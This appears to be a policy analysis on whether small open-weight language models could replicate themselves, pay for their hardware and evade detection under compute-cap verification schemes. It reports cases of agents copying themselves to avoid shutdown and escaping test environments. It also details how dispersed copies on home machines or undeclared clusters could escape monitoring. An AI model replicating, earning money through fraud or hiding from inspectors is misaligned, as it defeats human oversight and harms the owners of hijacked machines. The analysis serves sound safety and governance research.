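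In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asked language models to write a program that trains a new model, which must then reproduce the same program. This is quite different from copying an existing model, and the new models were tiny and could do nothing except reproduce the program. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B. Hintze also ran 18 models with up to 30 billion parameters locally at 4-bit precision, and none succeeded.

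Hintze overstates the case in concluding that models small enough to run locally can't yet write what they need to replicate themselves, because compressed versions of both successful open models fit on a gaming graphics card. Several of the larger local models also had only one conversation each in which to succeed. And a model that can copy its own weights doesn't need to write a new model from scratch.

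### Whether a capped developer could train such a model

The smallest model to succeed in the Fudan study probably took more compute than the strictest cap would allow. If the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which has 14.8 billion parameters by exact count, saw all of the family's 18 trillion training tokens, its training compute was

> 6 × 14.8 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Training Qwen3.6-27B on the same amount of text would take about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. These models show that a small model can have the necessary skills, but they don't show that a developer could train one from scratch within 10^24 FLOP. Better training methods or distillation might reduce the compute enough to fit within that limit. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed both runs.

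### Long tasks

Making one copy took about an hour in Air and colleagues' experiments. Keeping copies running might require an agent to work towards the same goal for weeks, and agents become less reliable as tasks get longer.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with a time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Suppose that fatal mistakes occur at a constant rate. The chance of finishing a task is then

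> 0.5^(task length ÷ time horizon)

An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete an eight-hour task 0.4% of the time and a month-long task practically never. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows why an agent can do well on short tasks and still fail at nearly all long ones.

Kim's tests on DeepSWE, whose tasks take an agent about 50 minutes on average, provide direct evidence about small models. Qwen3.8-27B solved roughly 40% of the tasks, with or without compression to 3 bits. A model on a gaming card can therefore sustain close to an hour of technical work with moderate success. However, the 50 minutes is the agent's working time, which METR's measure doesn't use, and developers train these models most heavily for software engineering.

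Comparisons between open and closed models give a less direct estimate. In 2025, AISI found that the best open models matched closed ones on METR's tasks after at most eight months, compared with four months on more standard benchmarks. AISI suggests that open models may struggle more with long tasks, or that their developers may tune them more heavily for well-known benchmarks. Air and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can handle doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a lag of eight months means that the best open models can handle tasks a quarter as long as closed models can.

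Most of the strongest open models are far too large for a gaming card. Puri analysed more than 5,000 open models and found that the number of parameters needed to reach a given average benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. If the same held for long tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model would trail a 300-billion-parameter one by another year, or three more doublings of task length. Added to the eight-month lag, this would limit the smaller model to tasks about a thirtieth as long as the best closed models can handle. The estimate is very rough, because Puri's benchmarks consist mostly of questions and the data come from different years. The gap could be larger if small models trail large ones by more on long tasks than on such questions.

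### Could a small model spread widely?

People who worry about small replicators often mean models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, expects that a rogue AI will soon be able to copy itself to thousands of computers and that no one will be able to shut it down. Progress between model generations supports the concern. In Air and colleagues' trials, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained full control of the target 36% of the time, while its successor, with the same number of parameters, did so 81% of the time.

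One objection is that replication in the real world involves much longer tasks than small models can handle. An agent may have to search for targets, break into machines with real defences, earn money and respond when a host cuts it off. Futurism reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, told The Guardian that Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly". He expects the results to look much less alarming in a company network with even moderate monitoring.

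Both sides can be right about the evidence, because surviving for months need not be one task that lasts for months. A copy on a stable machine can keep running with no effort at all until something goes wrong. An agent can also make many short attempts to replicate, and a failed attempt doesn't necessarily end the original copy. What matters for growth is how many working copies each copy makes before it goes offline:

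> new copies per copy = attempts before it goes offline × chance of success per attempt

The number of copies grows if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before it stops running, and shrinks if each makes fewer. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of one in three, a copy would need more than three attempts for the number to grow. At about an hour per attempt, it could make them in an afternoon if it had an unlimited supply of targets as easy as Palisade's. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeded against real machines, a copy working on one attempt at a time would have to survive for about six weeks to replace itself.

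Nobody has measured the real success rate. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is finding internet-reachable machines with suitable graphics cards and weaknesses that current open models can exploit. They didn't test how well an agent can search for such machines, which they expect would need better agent software than they used. The argument from task length is therefore strongest against copies that must earn enough to cover their costs or survive active attempts to remove them, and weaker against copies that spread quickly among neglected machines, if enough of those exist.

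Models between 7 and 70 billion parameters also differ widely in whether they can replicate and whether they fit on home hardware. None of the tests here shows a 7-billion-parameter model replicating, even on a prepared machine. A 14-billion-parameter model has done so, but only when it was given access. Models with around 30 billion parameters have also broken into easy targets, and they still fit on one gaming card when compressed. The weights alone of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 35 GB at 4 bits, more than any gaming card holds. For a copy on home hardware, premise 3 therefore depends mostly on models of roughly 14 to 40 billion parameters.

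### Small models and other harms

Small models can already contribute to harms that don't require replication. Puri estimated the computing needed for campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, based on real cases and on models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and found that nearly all the campaigns would run on consumer-grade hardware. In experiments Puri cites, people recognised deepfakes from a model with under a billion parameters only about 60% of the time, and models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones.

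These results don't apply to replication as a whole. A disinformation campaign consists of thousands of short texts or images, and one bad post does it little harm. A person chooses the victims, runs the accounts and fixes what breaks. A replicating agent has to do the equivalent work itself, and one mistake can end the attempt. Puri measured the hardware such campaigns need and acknowledges that models of this size may not yet be good enough to carry them out.

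The persuasion results bear on one of the four abilities, obtaining resources. An agent that can write convincing messages could trick people into giving it money or passwords. The models tested in RepliBench had some success at getting money from simulated people, so a small model might not need a large one's technical skill for this. It would still have to receive the money, spend it on hardware and keep track of what it had told each person.

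### No known escape with weights

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly known case of an AI system copying its own weights out of its developer's or user's control and keeping them running. O'Reilly knew of none in May. By the end of 2025, AISI had found little evidence of self-replication outside controlled environments. Air and colleagues note that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

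Several incidents in 2026 sound similar, but none involved such a copy. In April, Anthropic said a preview version of its Claude Mythos model had escaped a test environment, gained internet access and sent a message to a researcher. Air and colleagues point out that the model didn't transfer its weights or replicate. The OpenAI agents that hacked into several websites depended on a model running on the company's own systems. These incidents are evidence that leading models can get past barriers, which is one part of replication. They don't show that a model small enough for a home computer can do the same, or that any model has kept itself running after its developer lost control of it.

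In some experiments, models have tried to copy themselves without a direct order. In one of the Fudan scenarios, researchers asked an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B to keep the system operating during an upgrade that would shut it down, and the agent copied itself to another machine. But the request to keep operating was a strong hint. A lack of spontaneous attempts also offers limited reassurance, because a person could tell a small model to replicate, as the researchers did in nearly all these tests.

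## What it costs to keep copies running

Premise 4 is that small models cost less to run. This is clearly true of the minimum cost of getting one copy working, but less clearly true of the cost per token. On hard tasks, a small model can cost more per success than a large one.

### The least outlay

A copy of Qwen3.8-27B needs one gaming graphics card. TechRadar's *You can now rent a $3000 Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU* (around November 2025) priced an RTX 5090 at about $3,000 to buy or from $0.25 an hour to rent. A large mixture-of-experts model needs a server with several datacenter chips. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists one such chip, the H100, at $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. Amazon rents out a server with eight H100s for $47.76 an hour, paid in advance.

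According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly rate for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and chips for immediate rental were sold out. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the November 2026 median at $1.60 an hour for chips of the H100's generation and $5.45 for the newest ones. The newest group combines the RTX 5090, a gaming card, with datacenter chips that cost many times as much, so its median is a poor guide to gaming card rents.

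The calculations below assume hourly rates of $0.50 for an RTX 5090 and $3 for an H200, or $24 for a server with eight H200s. A month then costs about $365 for the RTX 5090 and $17,500 for the server. Compressing the large model to 4 bits could halve the number of chips it needs, but it would still cost more than 20 times as much to start as the small model. This comparison of starting costs is the strongest form of premise 4, because it doesn't require assuming how many agents the copy will serve.

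### How batching spreads the cost

To write one token with Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits, an RTX 5090 has to read 17 GB of weights, which takes about 9.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only a quarter of a millisecond. A single agent therefore leaves the card's arithmetic units idle about 97% of the time.

Serving software can avoid this waste by collecting requests from several agents into batches, so that each read of the weights serves them all. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, expresses the saving in a formula for a dense model on one chip, with texts short enough that the key-value cache doesn't matter. The time a chip spends per token is the larger of two quantities:

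> reading time = bytes of weights ÷ (batch size × memory bandwidth)
>
> arithmetic time = 2 × parameters ÷ operations per second

A bigger batch reduces the time per token spent reading the model's weights from memory, but not the time spent on arithmetic. Once the two are equal, adding another agent slows down the others without lowering the cost per token. An RTX 5090 running the 4-bit model reaches that point at about 37 agents, and an H100 running a 16-bit model at about 300. But the RTX 5090 has enough memory for only two long sessions, so it cannot use most of its arithmetic capacity for this kind of work.

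Batching saves less at first with a mixture-of-experts model than with a dense one, because tokens from different agents go to different experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in most of its layers and sends each token to eight of them. At 8 bits per weight, the server reads about 37 GB of weights to produce one token for a single agent. If the router spread tokens evenly, 80 agents would together use over 90% of the experts, and the server would read about 620 GB, or 17 times as much, to produce 80 times as many tokens.

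The agents can share the weights, but each needs its own cache, and in long sessions the caches account for most of the cost. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, must read 36 GB of cache for every token it writes when the text is 100,000 tokens long. At $2 per chip-hour, these reads alone cost $6.06 per million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has more than five times as many parameters, but its cache is a sixth of the size, so Erdil expects it to cost about a sixth as much to run on long texts. With enough agents sharing the weights, a model's cost per token depends more on the design of its cache than on its number of weights.

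### One agent and a thousand agents

Suppose each agent needs room for a 92,000-token session. On Qwen3.8-27B, that takes 6 GB of cache, which limits each gaming card to two agents. DeepSeek-V3 stands in here for newer models of the same design because its cache size is public. At Erdil's figure of 60 KB per token, it needs 5.5 GB of cache per session, plus 671 GB for its weights. A server with eight H200s can hold the weights and about 80 sessions. Several linked servers can share one set of weights and use the rest of their memory for sessions.

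| Agents | Qwen3.8-27B on gaming cards | Cost per agent-hour | DeepSeek-V3 on H200 servers | Cost per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 card | $0.50 | 1 server | $24.00 |
| 10 | 5 cards | $0.25 | 1 server | $2.40 |
| 100 | 50 cards | $0.25 | 2 servers | $0.48 |
| 200 | 100 cards | $0.25 | 2 servers | $0.24 |
| 1,000 | 500 cards | $0.25 | 6 servers | $0.14 |

Above about 200 agents, the large model becomes cheaper per agent than the small one, even though it has 25 times as many parameters.

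The crossing point depends heavily on the assumed prices. Halving the rent of a gaming card, or doubling the rent of a server, would move it to nearly 2,000 agents. The example also assumes fast connections between the servers, which usually means they are in the same data centre. If each server had to work alone, the large model would never cost less than $0.30 per agent-hour, and the costs wouldn't cross.

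Someone with 1,000 agents could also run the small model on datacenter chips. An H200 fits about 20 sessions of Qwen3.8-27B, at $0.15 per agent-hour, which is almost the same as for the large model. The costs are similar because nearly all of the memory holds caches, which are about the same size for both models. Using the smaller model therefore saves almost nothing on rent for a large population of agents.

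Speeds are similar too. If the hardware reaches half its theoretical limit, as in Kim's tests, and the sessions are half full on average, each agent writes about 40 tokens per second on a shared gaming card and a little over 30 on the six servers. At those speeds, a million tokens cost roughly $1.80 for the small model on gaming cards and $1.20 for the large one. Erdil used a model of the hardware, not measurements, to estimate a similar cost of $1.10 for DeepSeek-V3 on 54 H100s with 247 short texts in each batch.

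Once the hardware is running, its owner pays only for electricity. A gaming computer draws about 0.7 kW under load. At 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American households pay, it costs 13 cents an hour to run, or about 6 cents for each of two agents. A server drawing 10 kW costs $1.80 an hour whether it runs one agent or 80, and with 80 that is about 2 cents each. On electricity alone, the server becomes cheaper per agent than the gaming computer at around 30 agents.

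### Paying for failed attempts

An agent that fails still uses up tokens and rent. If the attempts are independent, and the agent can recognise a failure and try again without harm, then on average

> cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

Running a lone copy of a small model on a gaming card costs 1/48 as much per hour as running a lone copy of a large model on a server. If both models take equally long per attempt, the small one costs less per success as long as it succeeds more than 1/48 as often as the large one. It easily does on ordinary coding tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved about 40% of DeepSWE's tasks, so even a model that solved all of them would succeed only about 2.5 times as often.

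The small model's cost advantage can disappear on hard jobs. Suppose a job takes ten hours per attempt, and the small model succeeds 1% of the time and the large one 50%. The small model costs $5 per attempt, or $500 per success, while the large one costs $240 per attempt, or $480 per success. With 1,000 agents, an hour of the large model costs less than an hour of the small one, so the small model costs more per success on any task at which it fails more often.

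The formula also makes small models look better than they are, because they can't do some tasks at all, and retrying those tasks only adds to the cost. Some failures, such as a rejected forgery, also rule out another try.

### Spending more on inference instead of training

A weaker model can also improve its chances by doing more computation on each task. It can reason at greater length before acting, explore several continuations and keep the best, or produce many complete answers and test them. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, an early study from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated how far this can replace training:

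| Type of task | Saving in training compute | Extra compute per task |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | about 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and harmless failures | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |

Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings only in programming problems and formal mathematics, where software can check each answer. Software can also check some parts of replication, such as whether a new copy responds to a question, but an agent can't test a thousand versions of a scam message on the same victim.

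*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a newer analysis, addresses the strictest cap. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it during a fellowship at the institute that proposed the cap, and compared published benchmark scores with the number of tokens that models used. To score 70% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. The models with less training therefore needed about 14 times as many tokens, although the paper gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25. The increase in computation is smaller than either ratio suggests, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and does less work per token. If both models were compute-optimal, the one trained with a tenth of the compute would have about a third of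 the parameters, and using 14 times as many tokens would take between four and five times as much computation.

In every release period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any given number. He also compared the two sizes of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model, trained with nine times as much compute, scored higher throughout. Its score also rose about five times as much per additional token on SciCode, a difficult scientific programming test. But the smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, which tests agents in simulated customer service. Extra inference therefore seems to replace training best on tasks that the small model already does fairly well.

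Two other sources agree. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* acknowledges that more inference is often a cheaper way than more reinforcement learning to improve a model's results on tasks it can already solve at least sometimes, but adds that such training also makes possible tasks that no amount of inference could. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a coding agent solved four of five tasks nearly every time, however much it reasoned, with one exception. When it had only the original bug report for one of those four tasks, its success rate was 47% with little reasoning and 99% with a lot.

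A training cap would give developers more reason to substitute inference for training. A developer who has reached the legal limit can't train a better model, but can still let the existing one reason for longer, and a company with more chips than it may use for training can use the rest for this. A runaway copy would then need to find the same extra computation to match the capped model's best results. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a shift towards inference would make open-weight models somewhat less important. The same reasoning applies to a copy on a gaming card, which can hold the whole model but can't give it as much computation as the developer does.

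The 14-fold ratio gives an idea of the cost. At low reasoning effort, about 90% of the tokens in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* are text that the model had already read in an earlier step. Of the rest, roughly a third is output. A DeepSWE session of 92,000 tokens with the same proportions would contain about 32,000 tokens of output. Suppose that a large model completes a task with that much output, and that a small model needs 14 times as much, spread over several attempts:

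| | Small model on gaming cards | Large model on servers |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per completed task | 450,000 | 32,000 |
| Cost with one agent | $1.40 | $2.10 |
| Cost with 1,000 agents | $0.80 | $0.04 |

These costs cover only the time spent generating text, at about 45 tokens per second for a lone agent on the card and 100 on the server. The lone small copy is still cheaper, and waiting for commands to finish would widen the gap, since an idle server costs much more than an idle card. But the small copy needs almost three hours for the task, while the large model needs about five minutes. For 1,000 agents, the large model is about 20 times cheaper per task. The ratio comes from exam questions, not agent work, so the true figures could be much higher or lower.

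### How fast prices are falling

Estimates of how quickly the cost of a given AI ability is falling vary widely, partly because studies measure different things. The price per token for a fixed level of performance has fallen fastest. Epoch AI found that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the performance level. But newer models often generate far more tokens per answer, so the drop in price per token can overstate the saving.

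Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by multiplying each model's prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. They used Internet Archive copies of price lists from April 2024 to October 2025 and kept only models that no earlier model beat on both price and score. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on science questions and competition mathematics. For software engineering, the closest of their tests to replication, they had only 21 data points, too few to show that the price fell at all.

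The decline was also uneven. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. To separate technical progress from competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which any company can offer, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. Prices still fell by a factor of about three a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. The total cost of running a benchmark nevertheless stayed flat or rose, because people moved to larger models that reason for longer.

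Newer estimates of how the price of completing a task changes range from a very fast decline to no clear decline. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, falls 73-fold a year. This is the median across several score levels. A weighted average that excludes the most extreme level is 27-fold. *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI by Emberson and Roodman (2026), estimates a 13-fold annual fall since 2023.

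In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds that his data don't establish any decline in the cost of a completed task once quality is held constant. He can't refute Emberson and Roodman either, because he had token counts from only one point in time and for only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in their data.

Zhu's results on token prices are more directly relevant to a runaway copy. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a token from a model of constant quality fell by about 40% a year, with a wide margin of error. Individual models' prices fell by only about 7% a year. The whole decline came from new models that offered more ability at similar prices. A copy that keeps running its original weights does not benefit from this. Its costs depend on rents and serving software, and rents rose in 2026. To become cheaper at the rate these studies describe, it would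 have to replace itself with a newer model, which may not continue the same project.

### When a copy can pay for itself

A copy that rents its hardware survives only if it earns or steals more than it spends. Leaving aside the cost of its tools and accounts, this means

> attempts per hour × chance of success × income per success > hardware cost per hour

A smaller model runs on cheaper hardware, but it also earns less, because it succeeds less often and may not be able to do the best-paid work. Suppose each attempt takes an hour. A lone small copy that rents hardware for $0.50 an hour and succeeds 40% of the time must earn $1.25 per success to cover its rent. A lone large copy that rents a server for $24 an hour and succeeds 80% of the time must earn $30. If 1,000 large copies share six of these servers, each must earn only 18 cents per success.

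At human wages, these sums look easy to earn. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models cost about 3% of what a person would charge for tasks at the limit of the models' abilities, where they succeed half the time. Ord is less sure this work will stay cheap. By his figures, models have grown 4,000-fold in seven years and now generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, so the cost of getting the best performance may be growing exponentially even as each operation gets cheaper.

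But a runaway copy can't expect human wages for honest work, because it also competes with other AI systems. Anyone can buy the output of an open model from a company that runs it in large batches. A lone copy on a gaming card writes about 45 tokens per second. At $0.50 an hour, that works out to $3.10 per million tokens, more than twice the cost of the large shared model in the example. The copy would lose money selling the same service at the same price, so it would have to find customers willing to pay more or do work that legitimate providers refuse, such as fraud. METR has tried to estimate how much revenue fraud could bring in.

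To grow, a copy also has to save enough to start another. If a small copy earns $0.60 an hour and pays $0.50 of that in rent, it saves ten cents an hour and needs 35 days to pay for a week on a second card in advance. A large copy could serve many agents and earn much more, but it would have to pay over $4,000 in advance for a week on a second server. For a single copy with little money, a low upfront cost can therefore matter more than a low cost per task.

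A copy on a hijacked computer pays no rent or electricity bills, so growth depends on finding machines with enough memory whose owners don't notice or object, rather than on price. A small model can run on many more of the world's computers than a large one can.

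## How hard copies on small hardware are to find

Investigators could find a runaway copy by looking for its hardware or by noticing what it does. Premise 5, that copies on small hardware are harder to find, mainly concerns the first method. A smaller machine uses less power and needs less cooling, so it stands out less. But a copy of any size has to rent, buy or break into its machine, and it exchanges data with other computers.

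Proposals for a training cap include a range of detection methods, because inspectors would need to know where the world's AI chips are. These methods are meant to detect large training runs, but some could also reveal copies of a finished model.

| Method | What it can show | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | cooling equipment, substations, waste heat | nobody's |
| Power records | a large load that stays the same day and night | electricity companies |
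| Chip registers | who owns each chip and where it is | manufacturers, sellers and owners |
| Cloud customer checks | who is renting a machine | cloud companies |
| Payment records | who pays for hardware, and with whose money | banks and payment services |
| Network traffic | which computers communicate, when and how much | network operators, or the machines contacted |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the methods in eight proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations, and six include satellite surveillance. Only two would make cloud companies check their customers, and only two would use financial intelligence. The proposals therefore focus mostly on finding hardware, which gets harder as the hardware shrinks.

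### Detection by the size of the site

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat reveals it in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how conspicuous this equipment is for data centres of three sizes. The last row adds a single gaming computer for comparison.

| Site | Power | Cooling | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | few other buildings of its size |
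| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | ordinary air-conditioning units | a 12-metre container |
| one gaming computer | 0.7 kW | the computer's own fans | any home |

The largest of these sites needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers next to a small building is suspicious. A site a tenth as large can use the same chillers as many ordinary buildings. A site with 100 H100-equivalents looks the same from the outside as any business with air conditioning.

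Electricity records are less distinctive. A data centre's load stays nearly flat, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW. At that size, power records can shorten a list of suspicious sites but can't show what a site is used for. At 100 kW, the list would include many ordinary businesses.

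Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, and that detection gets much harder below that. This estimate assumes that nobody is hiding the site, and it depends heavily on one open-source program, written by Joshua Clymer, that classifies satellite images. In its test, the program found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below it, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show exactly where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better than public research.

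Scher and colleagues similarly expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

A site can run many agents before it becomes conspicuous. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, enough for a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B and about ten sessions of 92,000 tokens each, so ten thousand H100s could run about 100,000 agents. With the much larger DeepSeek-V3, they could still run nearly 70,000. Satellite images would reliably find a population of agents only if tens of thousands of them ran in one place, whether the model was large or small.

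### Clusters that nobody has to monitor

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing capacity or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s (1,280 GB). Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them, or if they work together over a network. Clusters above either limit would have to be in declared facilities, where inspectors would check that the chips do what their owners say. A runaway copy there would be undeclared work, so inspectors might find it.

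The limit makes sense for training, which would take years on 16 H100s even at the lowest proposed cap. Few individuals own that many, since they cost around $500,000 in 2025. Running a finished model takes far less. The number of parameters that fit in the permitted memory at 4 bits is

> 1,280 GB × 8 ÷ 4 = 2,560 billion parameters

In practice, file overhead and the key-value cache bring the limit closer to two trillion parameters, which still covers nearly every open model. Even the eight-H200 server for the trillion-parameter MiMo-V2.5-Pro has only 1,128 GB of memory and the computing capacity of about eight H100s. Both figures are below the declaration limits, so its owner would not have to declare it.

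One such cluster of sixteen H100s can also hold DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits and about 110 sessions of 92,000 tokens, so ten clusters could run 1,000 agents. If the ten worked together, they would count as one cluster under the definition and have to be monitored. But inspectors would have to find out about the connection without visiting any of the ten.

The unmonitored clusters would be big enough to run copies of both large and small models. This considerably weakens premise 5, which implies that only a small model's copies could run on hardware that inspectors don't watch.

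Scher and colleagues expect registration to take longer for smaller clusters. In their timetable, authorities register every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest of the covered clusters within two years. The timetable lists "Never" for a single chip. Most of the world's AI chips are in large clusters, so inspectors would account for most chips long before they found most clusters.

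For clusters of about 16 chips, they rate four methods as very useful to a country's own authorities: mandatory reporting, programmes that buy or store chips, sting operations and monitoring of the black market. These methods all concern people who own or trade chips, and none would reveal a copy on a hijacked machine, because the owner could register the machine truthfully without knowing what was running on it.

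### Why the limits stop short of gaming cards

A lower limit would soon cover ordinary computers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that 100 high-end gaming cards have the same computing power as 33 H100s. To check how tens of AI chips are used, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards, which anyone can buy in a shop.

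By the same ratio, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents corresponds to about 48 gaming cards, and the memory limit to 40 cards with 32 GB each. A visual-effects studio or a large gaming café could own that many, so the strictest proposal already comes close to regulating consumer hardware. A single gaming card, which is enough to run two agents, is far below either limit.

Baker and colleagues therefore restrict their study to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They see an advantage in leaving small users alone, because it limits the potential for government overreach. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think doing so would be wrong even if it worked.

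Leaving small users alone is a safety risk because, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, a leading model may not need to run on a large scale to be dangerous. They describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance and think two might work for small deployments: security features built into AI chips, and devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Either could help confirm that a model's weights stay on approved hardware.

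The other four are poorly suited to finding small deployments. Sensors that measure power use have a margin of error large enough to hide a small deployment. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work depend on people who know about a violation, and a small deployment needs few people, or possibly none if it is a runaway copy.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that monitoring every running copy of a model is difficult because inspectors first have to know about all of them. It suggests keeping the weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring that building closely. That could protect a secret model of any size, but it can't help with a model whose weights are already public, and the small models in the replication tests all had public weights.

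### How many machines could host a copy

Registers look more promising than satellites, though only for the chips they cover. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to hunting for hidden data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and scattered data centres can increasingly train a model together. Inspectors could count the chips in each building and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips could also report their rough location by measuring how long signals take to travel between them and servers in known places. This depends on protecting the secret key that each chip uses to identify itself.

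Public research has traced most datacenter chips to an owner. Using data from Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten report 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of these to specific companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. More investigation could probably reduce the number without a known owner to around a million.

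Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s had probably reached China that way.

Nobody keeps a comparable register of gaming cards, so any figure is a rough estimate. Valve, which runs the games shop Steam, reported 132 million monthly users in 2021. In its voluntary hardware surveys of 2025, about 1% of computers had an RTX 4090, a card with 24 GB of memory. That suggests more than a million machines with this card. Including other cards with at least 24 GB, the total may be two to four million, and many more machines have 16 GB. The surveys miss people who don't play games, and the computers surveyed may be switched off most of the day.

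If every datacenter chip were in a server of eight, there would be about 2.5 million servers, and many of them could hold a model of several hundred billion parameters. A 27-billion-parameter model needs only one of those chips or one gaming card, so it has roughly 23 million possible hosts, about nine times as many. Most of the additional hosts are in the same data centres, under the same owners, but the important additions are a few million machines in homes and small businesses.

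A cloud company bills its chips by the hour and employs people to watch for misuse, so a copy on a stolen server takes up capacity the company expects to sell. Nobody is paid to watch a home computer, but its owner may still notice a copy running on it. A 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B fills most of a gaming card's memory, leaving too little for a demanding game. Running day and night, the computer would use about 510 kWh a month, more than half of what an average American household uses, and add about $92 to the monthly electricity bill.

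### A thousand agents in homes and on servers

Suppose 1,000 agents run either on 500 gaming computers or, if they use a large model, on six linked H200 servers.

| | 500 gaming computers | Six linked H200 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Computing capacity | about 165 H100-equivalents | about 48 H100-equivalents |
| Power | 350 kW, spread over 500 places | 60 kW in one place |
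| Recognisable from outside | no | no |
| Monitoring under Scher and colleagues' rule | not if each computer is separate | yes |
| Rent per month, if the copies pay | about $180,000 | about $105,000 |
| Agents lost if one computer or the server site is shut down | 2 | 1,000 |

A satellite would not reveal the six linked servers or the gaming computers. The servers use less power than the container-sized site in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, and the gaming computers are spread over hundreds of ordinary buildings. Only a register or an inspection would distinguish the two groups, because the six linked servers together exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

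The bigger difference appears after somebody finds a machine. If each machine has an independent chance p of discovery in a given month, the chance that investigators find at least one of n machines is

> 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each machine has a 1% chance of being found in a given month, investigators would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 500 gaming computers that month, but only a 6% chance of finding at least one of the six servers. They would therefore be much more likely to learn that the small copies exist. But on average they would find only five of the 500 computers that month, which would stop ten agents. Finding one of the linked servers would lead them to the other five.

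A dispersed population is therefore easier to discover but harder to remove, so whether it is "harder to find" depends on which is meant. The 500 copies could keep their numbers steady by making a total of five new copies a month. To shrink the population, defenders would have to find copies faster than the copies spread.

The independence assumption probably makes the copies seem harder to find than they would be. They would share the same weights and agent program, and probably the same habits, so investigators could learn a lot about the others from one captured machine. A security company could add the files to those its antivirus software searches for, which would raise the chance of discovery on every computer running that software. Copies could still hide on neglected machines without such software, which the Palisade experiment suggests are also the easiest to break into.

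### Payments, customer checks and traffic

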